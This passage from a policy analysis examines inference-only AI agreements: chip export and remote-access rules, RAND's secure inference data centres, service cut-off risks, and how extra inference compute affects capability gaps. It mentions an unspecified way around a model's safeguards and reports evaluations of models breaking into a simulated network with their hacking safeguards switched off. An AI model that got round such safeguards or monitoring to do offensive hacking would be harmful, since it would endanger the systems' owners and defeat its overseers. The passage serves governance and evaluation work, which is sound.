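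The agreements with Gulf states involve far more hardware. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, where American companies would operate the data centres. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary deal would allow the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building there. American providers would thus run most of the campus, and G42 would own its share.

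In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Those requirements were meant to keep the chips from being passed on, and neither announcement limited the chips to inference. With 35,000 GB300s, a company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in roughly a day. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* sets out a nine-month research programme on the security risks of such sites.

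### American rules on remote access

Export controls traditionally apply to goods that cross a border. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips it was not allowed to buy by renting them in another country. Senator McCormick's office (2025) complained that foreign companies could train models this way and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had no authority to require a licence.

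The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that authority. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, recommends that the Senate widen the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure.

BIS has meanwhile used its existing power over the chips themselves. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. This part of the rule appears not to cover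 data centres in the United States, because their chips are not exported.

The stated aim of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. But the licence requirement in its summary depends on who the customer is and how much compute it gets, so a Chinese company that rented the chips only to run a chatbot would apparently trigger it too. The summary exempts one kind of work, commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat. The exemption doesn't distinguish between training these systems and running them.

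The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company can't. This favours provider-run sites over owned chips, though the aim is to prevent smuggling rather than training. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

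### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. China would prohibit some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and require permission for others.

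The draft treats services differently from transfers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not providing access through an API. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that websites and mobile apps are also exempt, even if the model behind them is restricted. The account added that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas.

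Under this draft, a Chinese company could give the imagined country access to a restricted model through an interface without an export licence, but it would need permission to install the model in a data centre on the country's territory. An inference-only agreement might make a similar distinction between remote access and local installation. However, the draft is meant to keep technology from leaving China, and it would not restrict foreigners from training models on synthetic data they generate with the service.

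None of these programmes and rules separates inference from training. The American rule on remote access comes closest in its stated aim, but a government that wanted to allow inference under it would have to write that distinction into the licences.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

A provider may hesitate to place its best model in another country, even at a site it runs itself, because the host could try to steal the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility that would run trained models while protecting them from the most capable foreign intelligence services. The facility is meant to reach Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale RAND introduced in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines this level as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's best-resourced hackers.

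RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. One example is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Data passes between the parts under rules that engineers have checked with formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to show that a system meets its specification. The designers would also leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, from the overall plan down to the circuits, so that attackers have less to exploit.

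Parts of this design would help an inference-only agreement. If nobody can change the software, nobody can turn it into a training program, and narrow one-way links would make it harder to bring in new weights or exchange gradients with another site. But RAND designed the facility to protect its operator from outsiders, so a recipient that operated it could replace the software. The provider or a joint team would therefore have to supervise construction and approve every later change.

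RAND names three practical restrictions: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. An AI agent that has to search the web or use a ministry's databases would be difficult to run there. Model updates and repairs would take longer than in an ordinary cloud. RAND recommends such data centres for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than for general use. It thinks builders could start now with proven technology, with detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

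A secure building also can't stop the host country from cutting off its electricity or arresting its staff, so the host could end the service even if it failed to get the weights.

### Dependence, cut-off and surveillance

Recipients can lose access to a hosted service suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

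Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again about a week before Fable returned worldwide. Foreign customers waited until 30 June, 18 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

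None of those foreign customers had broken a rule. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around Fable would have had to switch to an older model or to paper within hours. A recipient that has given up training its own frontier models is more vulnerable than an ordinary customer because it can't build a replacement during a long suspension.

Dependence also grows with use, as staff learn one system and companies build products on it. An adapter trained for one model doesn't work on another. The provider can raise prices, or retire a model that the recipient has spent a year testing for medical use.

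Hosted services also create a risk of surveillance, because whoever runs them can usually read the prompts, which may include cabinet papers or patients' records. Anthropic required Fable's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Hosting the service on the recipient's territory keeps the data in the country, but American law can still require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad. Confidential computing could hide the prompts from the operator, but it would also make it harder for the provider to notice misuse, or a large order of synthetic text split among many accounts.

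### Guarantees of supply

A recipient can spread its services over several suppliers, with enough spare capacity among them to cover for one that fails. In the example of 2,000 H100s, two suppliers would each need enough chips to serve the whole country, or 4,000 in all. Three suppliers would each normally serve a third of the country but need enough chips to serve half, or 3,000 in all. The country should also keep its own copies of its fine-tuning examples so that it can adapt another model quickly.

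Using several suppliers from one country gives little protection against that country's government. The June order affected two models from one company, but a broader order could cover every American model. A Chinese supplier would protect against that, but it carries the same risk from the Chinese government, and the United States might object to sharing a ministry's data with it.

A reserved-capacity contract sets aside chips for one customer, which protects the recipient from shortages and from being outbid when demand rises. It doesn't override an export order, so the provider's government would have to make its own promise. A treaty could require 90 days' notice before any suspension, compensation for an unjustified one, and a finding by a joint body that the recipient had broken a specific rule. Governments would probably want an exception for emergencies, and most disputes would then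 be about what counts as an emergency.

The provider has a reason to limit its promises of continued service, because withdrawal is its main means of enforcement. If it could never cut off the service, a recipient caught training in secret would lose nothing. The notice period for withdrawal could be short for proven violations and long for everything else.

A third party could also hold an encrypted copy of the model and release it if the provider stopped the service without cause. Attestation could restrict the decryption key to machines running approved software. The provider would have to trust the third party with its most valuable asset, so this arrangement is more realistic for a published or older model.

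The most dependable guarantee is a small reserve that the recipient owns. In the example, 96 H100s would hold six copies of the model and supply about 5% of the usual tokens, enough for emergency rooms and a few essential offices. The chips would cost about $3 million at the price Scher and colleagues use. If the country used them all for training, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten months, so inspectors would still have to visit. Chips with one model built in would remove that worry, but the reserve would fall further behind each year.

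## Whether the capability gap survives test-time scaling

An agreement can stop a recipient from training a better model, but the recipient can still get better results from its existing model by using more inference compute on each task (test-time scaling). If a provider wants its own AI systems to stay more capable than the recipient's, it needs to know how much of this capability gap the extra compute can close.

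### Ways to spend more inference

The simplest way to use more compute at test time is to let a model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can notice a mistake and try another approach. An AI agent can also run its code, read the error messages and fix what failed. Alternatively, an operator can run the same task many times and keep the best result, or divide a large job among agents that work in parallel and check each other's results.

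In search, software explores many partial solutions and uses most of its compute on the promising ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it played without searching. (Elo ratings are based on results between players, and a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one.) The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so search alone took the same model from professional level to far beyond any human.

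### Many attempts and imperfect checkers

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker identifies any correct answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 5%, it is 40% for 10 attempts, 92% for 50 and 99.4% for 100. A model that usually fails on a single attempt can therefore become reliable with a hundred times the compute.

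Few tasks have a perfect checker. Computer-verifiable proofs and programs with thorough tests come close, but medical advice does not. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 attempts right, a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept those 50 and about 48 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right only about half the time, and more attempts don't change that. Choosing the most common answer requires no checker, but it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30% of the model's answers are right and 40% repeat the same wrong answer, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

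McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much models benefit from being told whether their answers are right. The tests were run at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 percentage points when the software told them whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate the gain without feedback, because a question counted as solved if any of the answers was right.

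Attempts are also rarely independent. A model might have an average success rate of 5% because it solves a tenth of the problems half the time and never solves the others. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve 10% of them, not the 99.4% expected if attempts were independent. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their software stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. This ended 30% of runs, even though the model was told each time that its answer was wrong. Only 5% of runs ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would probably have turned few of the failures into successes.

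### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, more tokens than published tests usually allow. When a run grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
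| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones mostly kept improving, though the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

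Results also depend on how a model's tokens are divided between runs. With the same total token budget, ten short runs solved 61% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions and one long run solved 42%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath the average difference was only 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with a single long run.

Hacking tasks had the most room for improvement. All ten models that AISI tested on short hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Runs at the 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10 on average.

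AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the horizon of one recent model grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For frontier models, it grew from about 2 hours to 14.

Part of this growth has little to do with better reasoning. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks need more tokens because they involve more work. An agent can't write a large program in fewer tokens than the program contains. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

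Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, built a test called MirrorCode for the longest of these tasks. An agent must recreate a whole program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly. Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Clark (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

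Other evidence suggests that there is a limit to the capability that extra spending can buy. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Because there are few tasks that an agent can do but a person can do more cheaply, extra spending soon stops helping. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept finding better solutions as budgets grew, but at the largest budgets a tenfold increase gained them less than 400 Elo points. Making ten times as many independent attempts gains 400, so by then the agents were getting no more from extra tokens than they would have by starting afresh each time.

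### Three gaps

A provider can be ahead because its systems can do harder tasks when spending is unlimited, because they can do a given task at lower cost, or because it can run more copies at once. Extra inference compute affects each of these leads differently.

Models can differ greatly in the hardest task they can complete. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That model's fastest run took 5 hours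 and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute.

Repeated failure doesn't prove that the older model could never succeed. A model with a 5% success rate fails 12 times in a row more than half the time, and a few hundred attempts would almost certainly include a success. But hundreds of attempts on a real network would probably alert its defenders.

The cost of a given task falls quickly as models improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that both solved about 27% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to do this, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. A recipient with an older model therefore pays more for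 the same work, but it can compensate by using more chips.

The number of copies a fleet can run depends on its size and on how much compute each copy uses. Ord points out that if each task uses a hundred times as much inference, a fleet can do only a hundredth as many tasks. A recipient that relies on heavy inference to match a better model can therefore do so for only a few tasks at a time.

### An older model with ten times the compute

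Suppose a provider runs a newer model on 10,000 H100s, and a recipient runs an older one on 100,000. Each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second. For a routine task, the newer model needs 5 million tokens and the older one 43 million, as in Epoch AI's comparison. Their time horizons are the two pairs that AISI measured. These numbers come from different tests and models, so the example shows only how the gaps can diverge.

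| | Recipient | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 8.6 trillion | 0.86 trillion |
| Routine tasks per day | 201,000 | 173,000 |
| Time horizon at 2.5 million tokens per task | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Time horizon at 50 million tokens per task | 4 hours | 14 hours |
| Tasks per day at 50 million tokens each | 173,000 | 17,300 |

On routine work, the recipient's extra chips slightly more than make up for its older model. The recipient can also give each task ten times as many tokens. If the time horizon grows steadily between AISI's two budgets, the recipient's model would reach a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes with 25 million tokens, which is longer than the provider's model reaches with 2.5 million.

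But the provider can also use more tokens on an important task. Its smaller fleet can still run more than 17,000 tasks a day at 50 million tokens each, so it can reach the 14-hour horizon without more chips. The recipient would need about 400 million tokens per task to match that, assuming its curve kept rising at the same rate. The provider could then increase its own tokens per task again. Ten times the compute therefore lets the recipient do much more work, but doesn't give it a lasting lead on the hardest tasks.

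### Training limits and inference scaling

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens rules based on training compute, because a small training run no longer means a weak system. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference and perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement caps new models at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would allow this one. Ord adds that people could afford a very large increase in inference for a few important tasks. Access to inference compute would also matter more, and possession of the weights somewhat less.

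In 2023, before today's reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could cut training compute by about 90% by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds in recent results that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as many inference tokens to perform as well. However, the token counts given for its main example, a test of graduate-level science questions, are 1.6 million and 111,300, a factor of only 14. Smaller models use fewer operations per token, so the difference in compute is probably smaller than the difference in tokens.

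If making up each tenfold difference in training compute takes 25 times as many tokens, a thousandfold difference would take about 16,000 times as many, which is close to Ord's 10,000. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord differ on how far extra inference can make up for less training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off in every period studied, so a model may stop improving long before it has made up a thousandfold difference. Ord acknowledges these plateaus but notes that companies keep finding ways to use more inference before reaching them.

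Stronger models also benefit from more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from additional tokens, though on one easier test the smaller model gained more. AISI finds that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so the gap on hard tasks tends to widen when both models use more inference compute.

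This reply is reassuring for a provider that mainly wants to stay ahead, but much less so for one that fears a particular ability, such as breaking into power stations. Extra inference could give the recipient's model that ability even while the provider's model stays well ahead. An inference-only rule does at least stop the recipient from training a better model on the improved answers, as long as no other country does that training for it.

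### Caps on total inference

A cap on a recipient's total inference compute limits how many tasks it can do, but has little effect on how hard each task can be. The recipient in the hosted-service example has 2,000 H100s, which produce 173 billion tokens a day. If an hour of skilled work takes 5 million tokens, that is about 35,000 hours of work a day, or what about 4,300 people would do in eight hours each. Halving the fleet would halve that output, but would still leave enough compute for more than 1,700 tasks a day at 50 million tokens each. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens.

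Caps are therefore useful against dangers that depend on scale, such as thousands of AI agents doing AI research or attacking many companies at once. Inspectors can count chips more easily than tokens, so a cap on chips would be easier to enforce. But the same number of chips could do more work each year if the recipient kept receiving better models. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, the same spending buys five to ten times as much work after a year, though part of that increase comes from cheaper hardware.

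A provider of a hosted service can also cap the tokens used on each task. This would affect a hospital very little if its tasks resemble those in HealthBench, where scores barely improved beyond 16,000 tokens. The same cap would rule out long hacking attempts, but also most serious software work. Users could try to avoid it by saving their progress and starting a new session, so the provider would have to recognise connected requests. With raw compute, the recipient sets its own token limit for each task.

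### A delay in supplying new models

The provider could instead supply each model some months after its release. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, a six-month delay would make the recipient's time horizon 2.4 times shorter than the frontier's, and a one-year delay would make it 5.9 times shorter.

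The recipient can close some of the gap by using more inference compute. The weaker of AISI's two examples had a sixfold increase in time horizon with 20 times as many tokens, so a recipient a year behind might need about 20 times the provider's token budget for each task. It could do this for a few important tasks but not for a whole economy. The provider could also use more tokens, and AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so the delay would matter more when both sides use large budgets.

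Models with downloadable weights limit how long a delay can be. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites its July estimate that the best of these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A recipient with raw compute could download one of them, unless the agreement restricts the recipient to a list of permitted models. A longer delay therefore works only if the provider controls which models run.

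A delay also puts the recipient's defences at a disadvantage, because its hospitals and power companies may face attackers who already have the newer model. The provider could reduce this harm by using the newer model to look for flaws in the recipient's software and sharing the fixes before the model's general release.

### Limits on certain uses

Restricting only particular uses would preserve most of the benefits. A provider could allow medicine, teaching and ordinary office work without special conditions, and require approval for using large amounts of compute on hacking or AI research. These limits work best in a hosted service, where the provider can filter requests and investigate unusual ones. If the recipient runs its own chips, checks that keep prompts secret can't enforce them.

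The provider also has to know which uses are dangerous for a given model, and a test that allows too few tokens can be misleading. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. Before supplying a model, the provider should test it with at least as many tokens as the recipient could use on one important task. It should repeat the test when the recipient gets more compute, or when new software lets the model use compute more effectively.
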